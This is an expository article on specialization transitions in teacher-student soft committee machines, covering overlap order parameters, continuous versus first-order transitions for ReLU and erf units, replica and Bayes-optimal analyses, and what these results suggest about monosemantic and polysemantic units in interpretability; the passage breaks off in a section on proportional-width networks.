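# Specialization transitions in teacher-student committee machines and what they say about monosemantic units

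## Teacher and student networks, and what it means for a unit to stand for one feature

A committee machine is a neural network with one hidden layer whose output is a vote, a sum or an average over its hidden units. Physicists took up the model in the early 1990s because they could solve it. Using methods first developed for disordered magnets, they could predict how much error remains after a very large network of this kind learns from a given number of examples. *Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) reviews that work, including the result that a committee machine does no better than a linear model when examples are scarce. Past a critical amount of data, each hidden unit comes to match one unit of the network that produced the examples, a change called the specialization transition.

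A similar question has since come up in interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks. Some hidden units in image models respond to one recognizable thing, such as a curve. Many others, especially in language models, respond to several unrelated things, and researchers have no settled account of when training produces each kind. The committee machine might be a simple enough model for us to calculate the answer.

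### The model

A hidden unit takes N input numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function g, the activation function. In the soft committee machine, as Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, write it, the output is a plain sum over K such units, scaled by 1/√K. For an input vector ξ and weight vectors w₁ to w_K, the two most studied versions are:

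- with ReLU, the rectified linear unit: output = (1/√K) Σₖ max(0, wₖ·ξ/√N)
- with erf, an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1: output = (1/√K) Σₖ erf(wₖ·ξ/√(2N))

Training changes only the vectors wₖ, whose length stays at √N. The machine is called "soft" to distinguish it from an older one in which each unit gives a binary output and the majority determines the result.

The training examples come from a second network of the same form, the teacher, with M hidden units and fixed weight vectors B₁ to B_M. In the standard version, these vectors also have length √N and are mutually orthogonal. Each input consists of N independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one. The teacher computes an output for each of P inputs, and the network being trained, the student, adjusts its weights to reproduce those outputs. The student's generalization error ε is the expected squared difference between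 its output and the teacher's on a new input. Most of these papers multiply this quantity by one half.

When one network learns to reproduce another, the experimenter has a complete list of the M features the student should find, because the experimenter specified the teacher. No natural data set provides such a list, and none exists for a language model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) cited this lack of ground truth as their reason for using synthetic data in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven language models for single units tied to any of more than 100 properties of text, such as being Python code. They found good candidates but judged that conclusive statements about units with one meaning "remain methodologically out of reach". The teacher-student setup removes that obstacle but is less realistic,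 since a feature here is only a direction in noise.

### Overlaps

The natural measure of a student's progress is the angle between its weight vectors and the teacher's. The overlap of student unit k with teacher unit m is

Rₖₘ = wₖ·Bₘ / N,

which, given the fixed lengths, is the cosine of that angle: 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones, −1 for opposite ones. All the overlaps together fill a table with K rows and M columns, the overlap matrix. The table below shows it for K = M = 3 in three states, with numbers made up for illustration. Each cell lists a student unit's overlaps with teacher units 1, 2 and 3.

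| | Random | Unspecialized | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unit 1 | 0.02, −0.04, 0.01 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.02, 0.95, 0.02 |
| Student unit 2 | −0.03, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.95 |
| Student unit 3 | 0.01, 0.02, −0.02 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.95, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Error ε (ReLU) | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Before training, the overlaps scatter around zero with a typical size of 1/√N, or about 0.03 for a thousand inputs. In the unspecialized state, every student unit overlaps equally with all three teacher units. The value 1/K in that column is what Oostwal and colleagues found for large K. If the student's weight vectors are at right angles to one another and every overlap equals 1/K, then they have the same sum as the teacher's, even though no single student vector matches a teacher vector. In the specialized state, each row has one large entry, and no two are in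 the same column.

The specialization Δ = R − S distinguishes the last two states, where R is a student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit and S is its overlap with each of the other teacher units. Δ is 0 in the middle column and 0.93 in the right-hand column.

### Exchangeable units

In the specialized column, student unit 1 matches teacher unit 2, which is as good as matching teacher unit 1. The network adds up its units' contributions, so swapping two student units along with all their weights leaves the output unchanged for every input. Three units can be ordered in six ways and ten units in more than 3.6 million. Every ordering gives the same output and the same training error, so the data cannot favor one over another.

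The unspecialized student shares this symmetry, since exchanging any two rows of its overlap matrix leaves the matrix unchanged. In the specialized student, the same exchange changes the matrix but not the output. The specialized student has settled into one of six equally good arrangements, determined by chance differences in the starting weights or by training noise. Physicists say that the permutation symmetry has broken. Similarly, the laws governing iron's atoms are the same in every direction, but iron becomes magnetized in one particular direction as it cools.

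Measuring specialization therefore requires pairing student units with teacher units first. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, choose the one-to-one assignment with the largest total overlap. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, describe the end state of learning as one-to-one alignment "up to permutation", which likewise leaves open which student unit matches which teacher unit.

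Specialization requires a nonlinear activation function. With a linear g, the output would depend only on the sum of the weight vectors. The unspecialized student in the table would then match the teacher's output exactly, and no amount of data could make it specialize.

### Order parameters and transitions

Order parameters describe a large network with a few numbers, much as temperature and density describe a glass of water well enough for most purposes, even though it holds around 10²⁵ molecules. A student with N = 1,000 and K = 3 has 3,000 weights, but in the symmetrical states above, three numbers summarize them all: R, S and the overlap C between two different student units.

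They suffice because the inputs are random. The weighted sum inside each unit adds up a great many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem the sums in all the units, student and teacher, follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The overlaps are the covariances of that distribution, and they determine it completely. Let F(ρ) be the average product of the activations of two units whose weight vectors overlap by ρ. Then

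- for ReLU, F(ρ) = ρ/4 + √(1 − ρ²)/(2π) + ρ arcsin(ρ)/(2π)
- for erf, F(ρ) = (2/π) arcsin(ρ/2)

and for K = M the generalization error is

ε = F(1) − F(R) + (K − 1) [½F(C) + ½F(0) − F(S)].

Setting C = 0 in this formula gives the bottom row of the table. The unspecialized student's error has already fallen by about four fifths from its initial value, although none of its units has specialized to a particular teacher unit. A falling error is therefore poor evidence that the units have specialized.

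How far learning gets depends on the data ratio α = P/(NK), the number of training examples per adjustable weight, which is roughly like the number of equations per unknown in algebra. For example, 6,000 examples for 3,000 weights give α = 2. Gabrié and colleagues divide by N alone, and Oostwal and colleagues write α for what is αβ here, where β is an inverse temperature. The training temperature, 1/β, comes from a type of calculation that doesn't follow any particular training algorithm. It assumes that training ends at random weights, with probability proportional to exp(−βE), where E is the total error on the training examples. At low temperature, only the best fits have appreciable probability. At high temperature, poor fits remain likely unless there is a great deal of data, and only the product αβ matters.

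As α grows, Δ can leave zero in two ways. In a continuous transition, it rises smoothly from zero at a critical ratio. In a first-order transition, it jumps to a finite value. Near a first-order transition, an unspecialized student can persist at data ratios where the specialized state is more probable, just as very pure water can stay liquid well below its freezing point. A training run may then get stuck in the unspecialized state. In calculations for soft committee machines at high training temperature, Oostwal and colleagues found a continuous transition for ReLU students and a first-order one for students with sigmoidal activations, such as erf, and three or more hidden units.

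### Matching and mismatched sizes

When K = M, the student can copy the teacher exactly, and most of the theory deals with this case. When K > M, the extra student units may represent the same teacher unit as another student unit or only add noise. When K < M, one-to-one matching is impossible, so either at least one student unit represents several teacher units or some teacher units go unrepresented.

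The size of K relative to the number of inputs, N, also matters. In a narrow network K is much smaller than N, and theorists either keep K fixed while N grows without limit or let K grow far more slowly than N. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, write that specialization was discovered in narrow networks, but they regard the limited range of functions these networks can express as their main weakness. They study proportional width, where K grows in step with N, so the number of examples has to grow as N². A student and a teacher with 500 units each have 250,000 overlaps between them, and Zhou and colleagues track the statistical distribution of these overlaps instead of their individual values. They also found that before specialization the individual overlaps stay as small as 1/√N, much like those of an untrained network, even while the student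 as a whole is learning the simpler components of the teacher's function.

### Monosemantic and polysemantic units

In interpretability research, Gurnee and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input that most humans would recognize. They call a unit monosemantic if it activates for exactly one feature, and polysemantic if it activates for several unrelated ones. A direction in noise is hardly recognizable in this sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the wider notion of a concept, a distinct and reusable unit of information that need not have a human name, and teacher units fit that description well enough. For a unit to count as polysemantic, it must activate strongly for two distinct concepts, and the paper also requires that interfering with those activations change the network's behavior with respect to both.

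Such questions make sense for single units only because the activation function acts on each unit separately. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. In a layer without such a function, one could rotate the axes, undo the rotation in the next layer and get a network that computes the same function, so no axis would be more meaningful than any other. The same nonlinearity allows a committee machine to specialize.

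The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions or units. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colors and two neurons. Red is the activity pattern (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). The three patterns point 120 degrees apart, so each color is distinguishable when it appears alone, but the first neuron's activity changes with all three. The drawback is interference, because a little of each color registers as a negative amount of the others. Elhage and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on artificial features and found that superposition appears when the features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs and two rarely occur together.

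Superposition implies polysemantic units, but units can be polysemantic without superposition. Barez and colleagues point out that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic units can arise even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. The unspecialized student with K = M looks like a clear case of this. It has three units and three features, but every unit mixes all three features. A student with K < M is closer to the situation that superposition describes.

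### Weights and firing

The overlap measures where a unit's weights point, whereas the definitions of monosemantic and polysemantic depend on which inputs make it fire. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) scores these two properties separately. Its inputs fall into clusters, and a different input direction determines the correct output in each cluster. The weight-based score is the cosine of the angle between a unit's weight vector and the plane spanned by a cluster's center and its predictive direction, taken for the best-fitting cluster. A unit counts as specialized if this score is at least 0.9. The firing-based score is the unit's mean squared activation on inputs from that cluster, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all clusters. With 25 clusters, a unit that fires equally on all of them scores 0.04, and a unit that fires on only one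 scores 1.

In the committee machine with random inputs, the two kinds of evidence are mathematically linked, because the function F converts any overlap between weights into a correlation between activations. For the ReLU students in the table, a specialized unit's activation has a correlation of 0.93 with that of its own teacher unit and about 0.01 with that of each other teacher unit, while an unspecialized unit's activation has a correlation of 0.27 with each of the three. Structured inputs don't guarantee this link. If two features tend to occur together, a unit whose weights align with one of them will also fire in the presence of the other, and Abedsoltan and colleagues found aligned units that were not selective. A language model has no teacher vector to compare the weights with, so researchers have to rely on when units fire.

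Specialized student units and monosemantic units also differ in how often they are active. A ReLU teacher unit is active on half of all random inputs, and so is a student unit that copies it perfectly. A monosemantic unit in a language model is supposed to be active only when its one feature, usually a rare one, is present.

If the units in the specialized phase are monosemantic, the critical data ratio is a calculable threshold at which units come to stand for single features, and the activation function helps determine whether they do so gradually or abruptly. This reading requires that aligned weights also produce selective firing when the inputs have structure. It must also account for students with fewer units than the teacher, which can't match the teacher's units one-to-one with any amount of data.

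## Equilibrium calculations for networks with few hidden units

Researchers find the critical data ratio by calculating a trained student's most probable overlaps for a given amount of data and training temperature. Schwarze and Hertz did this in the early 1990s for committee machines with binary hidden units, and in 1993 Kang and colleagues studied soft committee machines with a very large number of units. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, 1998) solves the soft machine for any fixed number of hidden units at high training temperature.

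When K = M, and K is large but much smaller than N, the calculation reduces to a function of one variable, the specialization Δ. This function is short enough to work through by hand, and it explains why ReLU students specialize gradually while erf students specialize abruptly.

### Lower error against fewer weight settings

A set of weights with total training error E has a probability proportional to exp(−βE). At high temperature, learning takes so many examples that chance differences between them average out, and E equals the number of examples P times the generalization error ε, which includes the factor of one half. The probability of a given set of overlaps is then proportional to exp(−βPε) times the number of weight settings that have those overlaps.

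That number shrinks quickly as a student unit aligns with a teacher unit. In N dimensions, the share of vectors whose cosine with a fixed direction is Δ is proportional to (1 − Δ²)^(N/2). With 1,000 inputs, vectors with a cosine of 0.5 are about 10⁶² times rarer than vectors at right angles to that direction. Specialized students are therefore the most probable outcome only when their lower error, added up over enough examples, outweighs their rarity.

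The other overlaps, S and C, settle much earlier. Both ReLU and erf have a linear component, and the sum of these components over all units depends only on the sum of the student's weight vectors. This vector sum has N numbers rather than NK, so the student can learn it from far fewer examples. For an unspecialized erf student, Biehl and colleagues found that KS = αβK/(αβK + π). This quantity is 1 when the student's vector sum matches the teacher's, and reaches one half at P = πN/β. By the time P is comparable to NK/β, the two sums agree. S must then equal (1 − Δ)/K, and C is of order 1/K², too small to affect the error.

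With these values, the error formula from the previous section becomes

ε(Δ) = F(1) − F′(0) − [F(Δ) − F′(0)Δ],

where F′(0) is the slope of F at zero. The term in square brackets is what a student gains by specializing, and the linear part of F contributes nothing to it. Error and rarity together give

f(Δ) = αβ·ε(Δ) − ½ ln(1 − Δ²).

The function f is the free energy per adjustable weight. The probability of Δ is proportional to exp(−NK·f), so a large network almost certainly has the value of Δ that minimizes f.

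### Gradual specialization with ReLU

For ReLU, the error is

ε(Δ) = 1/4 − [√(1 − Δ²) + Δ arcsin Δ]/(2π).

An unspecialized student has Δ = 0 and an error of 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.091. More data does not reduce this error as long as Δ stays at zero. For small Δ, the free energy is

f(Δ) = constant + ½(1 − αβ/2π)Δ² + (¼ − αβ/48π)Δ⁴ + …

With little data, the coefficient of Δ² is positive and f has its minimum at Δ = 0. The coefficient changes sign at αβ = 2π, or about 6.28, and above this value a small amount of specialization lowers f. The coefficient of Δ⁴ is 5/24 at the threshold. Because it is positive, f rises again at larger Δ, and the new minimum first appears right next to the old one. Its position follows Δ² ≈ (6/5)(αβ/2π − 1), so the transition is continuous and Δ grows as the square root of the distance from the threshold. This growth is steep at first, and Δ is already about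 0.33 with 10 percent more data than the critical amount.

Since only even powers of Δ appear, f has a second minimum at −Δ. Oostwal and colleagues found that in the limit of large K, students in this negatively specialized state have exactly the same error as positively specialized students. This is because max(0, x) = x + max(0, −x). A student unit pointing directly away from its teacher unit provides max(0, −x), and the remaining student units, each slightly aligned with that teacher unit, jointly provide x. The student unit pointing away depends on a single teacher unit but is active exactly when that teacher unit is inactive. With finite K, the error is slightly higher than in the positively specialized state.

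They also looked for both states in Monte Carlo simulations, which make random changes to the weights and accept or reject each one based on its effect on the training error. With N = 50, K = 4, β = 1 and 4,800 examples, students that started with a slight positive or negative specialization kept it, and the two groups had similar errors.

### A jump with sigmoidal units

For erf, the error is

ε(Δ) = 1/3 − 1/π − (2/π)[arcsin(Δ/2) − Δ/2],

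and the free energy for small Δ is

f(Δ) = constant + ½Δ² − (αβ/24π)Δ³ + ¼Δ⁴ + …

The benefit of specializing now starts at order Δ³, whereas its cost starts at order Δ². However much data there is, a slightly specialized student is therefore less probable than an unspecialized one, and only a strongly specialized student can be more probable.

To find where this happens, set the slope of f to zero and solve for αβ:

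- ReLU: αβ = 2πΔ / [(1 − Δ²) arcsin Δ]
- erf: αβ = πΔ√(4 − Δ²) / [(1 − Δ²)(2 − √(4 − Δ²))]

The table lists the value of αβ at which f is flat at a given Δ.

| Δ | αβ for ReLU | αβ for erf |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 6.28 | grows without limit |
| 0.2 | 6.50 | 129.9 |
| 0.4 | 7.27 | 72.5 |
| 0.6 | 9.15 | 61.0 |
| 0.8 | 15.1 | 76.6 |
| 0.9 | 26.6 | 124.2 |

The ReLU column only rises, so each amount of data above the threshold has one positive Δ, which grows from zero as data is added. The erf column falls to a minimum of 60.99 near Δ = 0.60 and then rises. Below 60.99 there is no specialized state. Above it, f has a minimum at the larger of two positive values of Δ and a maximum at the smaller one, which is the top of the barrier between that minimum and the unspecialized state.

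At first the specialized minimum is the higher of the two. The minima reach the same height at αβ = 69.09, where the most probable Δ jumps from 0 to about 0.755 and the error falls from 0.0150 to 0.0089. Both thresholds agree with those of Oostwal and colleagues, who warn against comparing 69 with ReLU's 6.28 because multiplying an activation function by a constant moves its threshold.

The barrier can keep an erf student unspecialized beyond this point. At αβ = 69.09, the top of the barrier lies about 0.028 above the two minima. Because f is a quantity per weight, this small difference adds up across the network. With 1,000 inputs and 10 hidden units, the large-K formula makes a student at the top of the barrier roughly 10¹²⁰ times less probable than one at either minimum. This estimate assumes that all units specialize together, so it leaves out students in which only some units have specialized,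 although Oostwal and colleagues expect such states in large networks.

A state is metastable if it persists even though another state is more probable. In the limit of large K, the unspecialized state stays metastable at every finite αβ. For a finite network, Biehl and colleagues calculated that the unspecialized state disappears at about αβ = 4πK, which corresponds to 4πNK²/β examples. With five hidden units, the specialized state appears at αβ = 44.3 and becomes the more probable one at 46.6, while the unspecialized state persists until 62.8. Even then a student may not reach the specialized state, because Oostwal and colleagues found that a negatively specialized state replaces the unspecialized one. With erf activations, this state generalizes poorly at any amount of data.

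Two hidden units are an exception. Exchanging R and S in a two-unit student only relabels its units, so f has the same value at Δ and −Δ, and its expansion in Δ has no Δ³ term. Biehl and colleagues found a continuous transition at αβ = 23.7 (they call this quantity α). With three or more units, the exchange is no longer a relabeling, and the transition is first-order.

Monte Carlo simulations at N = 50 and β = 0.8 confirm the kind of change the theory predicts, but networks this small can't test the thresholds precisely. With two units, the student-teacher overlaps formed one group at αβ = 15 and two at αβ = 40. With four units, they went from one group to two between αβ = 30 and αβ = 60. The low group then held about three times as many overlaps as the high one, as expected if every student unit matches exactly one of the four teacher units.

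### What decides between a gradual change and a jump

The difference between ReLU and erf can be read off from F. Written as a power series, F(ρ) = a₀ + a₁ρ + a₂ρ² + a₃ρ³ + …, and each coefficient aₙ measures how much of the activation function has Hermite degree n. (Hermite polynomials split a function into constant, linear, quadratic, cubic and higher components that are uncorrelated for Gaussian inputs.) For any activation function with a linear component, the free energy at large K is then

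f(Δ) = constant + ½(1 − 2a₂αβ)Δ² − a₃αβΔ³ + (¼ − a₄αβ)Δ⁴ + …

A quadratic component makes the unspecialized state unstable once αβ exceeds 1/(2a₂). A cubic component lowers f on the positive side of zero, so a minimum away from zero can become the lowest one before αβ reaches 1/(2a₂). Of these two components, ReLU has only the quadratic and erf only the cubic.

*Layered Neural Networks with GELU Activation, a Statistical Mechanics Analysis* (Richert, Straat and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the transition is continuous only for convex activation functions, which include ReLU but not erf. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is not convex because it dips below zero for negative inputs, but its transition is continuous for every steepness considered. At the standard steepness, the transition occurs at αβ ≈ 5.58, which agrees with 1/(2a₂).

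They then mixed GELU with erf and found that any share of erf, however small, turns the continuous transition into a jump. The power series explains both results. GELU is x/2 plus an even function, so it has no cubic component, and adding erf introduces one. The jump starts small and grows with erf's share.

The distinction between gradual and abrupt specialization is thus less robust than it appears from comparing ReLU with erf. An activation function can closely resemble GELU and still produce a first-order transition, although a very small jump would be hard to tell from a continuous change in a real network. Citton, Richert and Biehl (2024) use the same Hermite expansion to study gradient descent learning outside equilibrium in *On-line Learning Dynamics in Layered Neural Networks with Arbitrary Activation Functions*.

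### Replicas and lower training temperatures

The high-temperature calculation treats training error and generalization error as equal. At lower temperatures they differ, because the student can adapt to its particular training examples. The calculation must then include the normalizing constant Z, the sum of exp(−βE) over all weight settings, which is different for every training set. Typical behavior depends on the average of ln Z over training sets, which is hard to compute directly.

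Physicists avoid the difficulty with the replica method, which uses the fact that ln Z is the limit of (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n goes to zero. For a whole number n, Zⁿ describes n copies of the student, called replicas, that learn from the same examples. Physicists average Zⁿ over training sets to get a formula in n, then continue that formula to n = 0.

The copies also introduce new order parameters. Let q be the overlap between units with the same number in two different copies, and p the overlap between units with different numbers. The difference δ = q − p measures how similar each unit's function is in two students trained on the same data. To complete the calculation, one usually assumes replica symmetry, meaning that every pair of copies has the same overlaps.

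Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik, in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, published the first replica calculation for fully connected soft committee machines in 1999, using erf units. In March 2026 Afanah and Rosenow did the same for ReLU. Both papers define α as P/(NK). Afanah and Rosenow found that the transition remains continuous and occurs at

α = 2π/β + (π − 2)/2.

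The term 2π/β is the high-temperature result. The second term, about 0.57, is the data ratio that a student needs even at zero temperature.

For example, a network with 1,000 inputs and 10 hidden units has 10,000 adjustable weights. At β = 5, its critical data ratio is 1.83, or about 18,300 examples, whereas the high-temperature formula alone would give 12,600. Just above the threshold, Δ grows as the square root of the distance from it, and the error falls linearly. With 20,000 examples, 9 percent more than the critical number, the equations give a Δ of about 0.28, so the units are already clearly different from one another.

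With much more data, the error approaches 1/(2αβ) for both erf and ReLU. In the same network, 100,000 examples reduce it from 0.091 in the unspecialized state to about 0.01. Near a perfect copy of the teacher, the training error grows with the square of each weight's deviation, so noise at temperature 1/β adds 1/(2β) to the total error for each weight. The NK weights together add NK/(2β), and dividing by the number of examples gives 1/(2αβ). Biehl and colleagues give a value four times as large for erf, but their own free energy implies 1/(2αβ).

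For erf hidden units, Ahr and colleagues found a first-order transition at every temperature. At zero temperature it occurs at α = 1, where the number of examples equals the number of weights, and the error drops straight to zero. But the unspecialized state remains metastable at every α.

At zero temperature, ReLU students also jump to a perfect copy of the teacher, but only after partly specializing. In this limit, Afanah and Rosenow's equations have a solution in which δ equals Δ, and their shared value rises from zero at α = 0.57 to about 0.83 at α = 1. Above α = 1, the perfect copy has the lower free energy. A ReLU student with 10,000 weights would therefore begin to specialize at about 5,700 examples and match the teacher exactly from 10,000 on.

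The reliability of these results depends partly on replica symmetry, which neither paper proves. Afanah and Rosenow did not test whether their solution is stable when the copies are free to differ from one another. Gabrié and colleagues explain that replica symmetry holds when the assumptions about weights and noise built into the student match how the teacher produced the data. A zero-temperature student with weight vectors of the right length meets this condition if the teacher's vectors are random, because the labels contain no noise. This supports the value of 0.57. Any other temperature in effect assumes noise that isn't there, and whether the solution is stable in that case is an open question.

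The calculation also leaves open whether units specialize one after another during training, and it does not apply at proportional width.

### Weight decay and memorization

All the calculations so far fix the length of each student weight vector at the teacher's value, which gives the student information it would not normally have. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues, 2025) removes this constraint by letting the lengths vary, and adds weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, with strength λ.

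At β = 10 and λ = 0.1, they too found a continuous transition for ReLU and a first-order one for erf. At very low temperature and λ = 0.01, however, the transition was first-order for both, whereas Afanah and Rosenow found a continuous onset for ReLU at every temperature.

The two results are compatible because they concern different students. With fixed lengths, the zero-temperature student is equally likely to end at any weight setting that fits the data. With a fixed λ, the penalty also selects particular solutions among these settings. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues found that such a student passes through a different state, which they call memorization, before it specializes. In this state δ is positive but Δ is zero, so each unit does the same thing across students trained on the same examples, but no unit matches a teacher unit. The student then jumps from memorization to specialization.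 With the right amount of weight decay instead, the student came close to the lowest error any method could achieve. For noise-free data, this lowest error reaches zero at α = 1, as in the fixed-length calculations.

Ahr and colleagues had already found a similar state. Within the unspecialized state of their erf students, δ jumps to a positive value at a second critical data ratio, while Δ stays at zero. This ratio is α ≈ 6.2 for β = 100 and α ≈ 139 for β = 10. Agreement between networks trained on the same data is therefore weak evidence that their units represent the teacher's features, since the networks may have learned the same mixtures.

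To compare the theory with training, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues trained students with 500 inputs and K = 10 hidden units. They used Langevin dynamics, a form of gradient descent with added noise that, if run long enough, samples weights with the probabilities assumed in the theory. At β = 10, the measured overlaps and errors agreed well with the predictions, even though the theory assumes a large K. The main exception was due to metastability. Erf students that started near the teacher's weights stayed specialized at every data ratio where the theory allows specialization, but those that started from random weights specialized only at ratios above the predicted transition.

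Ordinary gradient descent needed even more data. From random starting weights, it reached the specialized state at α ≈ 2.3 for ReLU and α ≈ 2.5 for erf, or about 11,500 and 12,500 examples for 5,000 weights. Both values are well above the predicted transitions. With less data, its errors matched those of the memorizing state. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues suspect that gradient descent tends to find unusual weight settings that are too rare to affect an equilibrium calculation.

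## Limits on what any learner can extract when the network is wide

The thresholds in the previous section depend on the training temperature and weight decay, so they apply to particular ways of training. A more basic limit is how much information the examples contain about the teacher. No training method can reliably make the student's units match the teacher's unless the examples determine the individual teacher units. When they do, a student whose units remain mixtures has been trained badly or not for long enough.

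Theorists find this limit by studying a Bayes-optimal learner, which is given the teacher's architecture, the distribution of its weights and the amount of noise in the labels, but not the weights themselves. The learner uses the examples to compute the posterior, the probability distribution over possible weight settings given the data. It predicts the output for a new input by averaging the network's output over the posterior, and no other method has a lower expected squared error. When the label noise is Gaussian, the posterior is the distribution of an equilibrium student's weights at a training temperature equal to the noise variance.

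Given only the data, the teacher is statistically indistinguishable from a student drawn at random from the posterior, so a student overlaps with the teacher as much as with another student. The equilibrium of a Bayes-optimal learner therefore cannot be the memorizing state of the previous section, in which students agree with one another but not with the teacher. The equal overlaps also mean that a single student drawn from the posterior has exactly twice the error of the prediction averaged over the posterior.

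### Narrow machines and the computational gap

In *The committee machine*, Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018) proved that the replica formula for narrow networks is correct for a Bayes-optimal learner with a fixed number K of hidden units, under one technical assumption that they could not prove. The proof gradually transforms the learning problem into two much smaller ones that involve only K numbers at a time, and tracks how the free energy changes.

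They also built an algorithm for the same problem, a version of approximate message passing (AMP). For each input, AMP keeps an estimate of the K weights attached to it and of their uncertainty. In every round it predicts the sums inside the hidden units for each example, compares the result with the label and revises its estimates. In the limit of large N, a short set of equations predicts the overlaps after each round exactly. These equations converge to a stationary point of the replica formula, but not necessarily to the best one. AMP can therefore stop at an unspecialized solution even when the data favor a specialized one.

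The main example is the older committee machine, in which each hidden unit outputs only a sign and the network outputs the majority sign. The table gives the thresholds, measured in training examples per weight.

| Teacher | Event | α |
|---|---|---|
| Two units, Gaussian weights | Units specialize, continuously | 1.02 |
| Two units, weights of ±1 | Data determine the teacher completely | 0.77 |
| | AMP begins to specialize | 0.79 |
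| | AMP recovers the teacher completely | 1.00 |
| Many units, Gaussian weights | A specialized solution appears | 7.17 |
| | The specialized solution becomes optimal | 7.65 |

For two units with weights of ±1, the limit of 0.77 is close to the lower bound from counting bits. The teacher has 2N binary weights, or 2N bits. Each label is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities of one quarter, one half and one quarter, so it carries at most 1.5 bits. Therefore, no method could recover the teacher below α = 0.67. Between 0.77 and 1.00, the examples contain enough information to determine the teacher, but AMP does not recover it.

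This difference between the error achievable from the data and the error a feasible algorithm reaches is called a statistical-to-computational gap, and it becomes much larger with many hidden units. Above α = 7.65 the optimal learner specializes, and its error falls as 1.25/α. AMP's error stays at about 0.28, however many examples per weight it receives. Aubin and colleagues concluded that AMP cannot reach the optimum until the number of examples is on the order of NK², which is K times the number of weights. The erf students of the previous section needed the same order of data before their unspecialized state disappeared. Like erf, the sign function has no quadratic component that could make this state unstable.

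The gap is conjectured to apply to every fast algorithm. AMP is widely believed to be the best algorithm for this problem among those with running time polynomial in N, but nobody has proved it.

### Mixtures that span the right space

Wide networks have another way of learning without specializing, which two hidden units are enough to illustrate. Suppose the activation function is g(x) = x². If x₁ and x₂ are the sums inside the teacher's two units, its output is proportional to x₁² + x₂². Now give the student the weight vectors

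w₁ = (B₁ + B₂)/√2 and w₂ = (B₂ − B₁)/√2.

The sums inside the student's units are (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₂ − x₁)/√2, and their squares also add up to x₁² + x₂². The student therefore matches the teacher exactly on every input, even though each of its units mixes both teacher units in equal parts. Its vectors are the teacher's, rotated by 45 degrees within the plane they span, and any other angle would work equally well.

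The sum of squared overlaps is the same for a unit that copies B₁ as for the rotated unit w₁, which mixes the teacher's vectors. It is 1² + 0² = 1 for the copy and (1/√2)² + (1/√2)² = 1 for the rotated unit. By Pythagoras' theorem, this sum measures how much of a student vector lies in the plane of the teacher's vectors, regardless of its direction within the plane. Sums of higher powers depend on that direction, so they can distinguish the two units. The fourth powers, for example, add up to 1 for the copy and 1/2 for the rotated unit.

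A linear component in the activation function would remove this freedom for two units, because it also fixes the sum w₁ + w₂, which the rotation changes. With three or more units, the student can still rotate its vectors around the direction of their sum. The table compares a perfect copy of a three-unit teacher with a student rotated in this way. Both match the linear and quadratic components of the teacher's function exactly.

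| | Copy | Rotated student |
|---|---|---|
| Overlaps of unit 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.67, 0.67, −0.33 |
| Overlaps of unit 2 | 0, 1, 0 | −0.33, 0.67, 0.67 |
| Overlaps of unit 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.67, −0.33, 0.67 |
| Squared overlaps, summed for each unit | 1 | 1 |
| Fourth powers, summed for each unit | 1 | 0.41 |
| Error ε (ReLU) | 0 | 0.008 |

With ReLU units, the rotated student's error is 0.008. The error is higher, at 0.013, for a student in which each unit has an overlap of 0.95 with its own teacher unit and 0.02 with the others.

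In general, K units have (K − 1)(K − 2)/2 independent angles of rotation that leave both components unchanged. A network with 1,000 inputs and 10 hidden units has 36 such angles and 10,000 weights. The rotations are then a negligible share of the student's degrees of freedom, and even a small benefit from the higher components, added up over all the examples, selects the aligned arrangement. This is why the narrow ReLU students of the previous section align with single teacher units as soon as the quadratic component makes their unspecialized state unstable. With 500 hidden units, there are about 124,000 angles and 500,000 weights. Rotated students then vastly outnumber aligned ones, and the benefit from the higher components outweighs this only with enough data.

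Reordering the units is a much smaller freedom than rotating them. Five hundred units have about 10¹¹³⁴ orderings, but this number enters the free energy through its logarithm, about 2,600, which becomes negligible per weight as the network grows. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) use this contrast in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* to explain when specialization is possible. If the activation function is purely quadratic and the teacher's weights are Gaussian, nothing distinguishes one rotation from another, and no amount of data produces specialization. Any higher-order component in the activation function makes rotations distinguishable. So does the knowledge that every teacher weight is +1 or −1, because rotating such weights generally gives other values.

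### The universal phase and the specialization transition

At proportional width, the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights, and both grow as N². For example, a teacher with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units has 20,000 weights. The linear component of its function depends on only 200 numbers, so the student learns it almost immediately. The quadratic component is a symmetric table of 20,100 numbers, which the student can learn gradually from tens of thousands of examples. The cubic component has about 1.35 million numbers, too many for any student to learn separately from so few examples, so the student can only get them right by finding the 20,000 weights that generate them.

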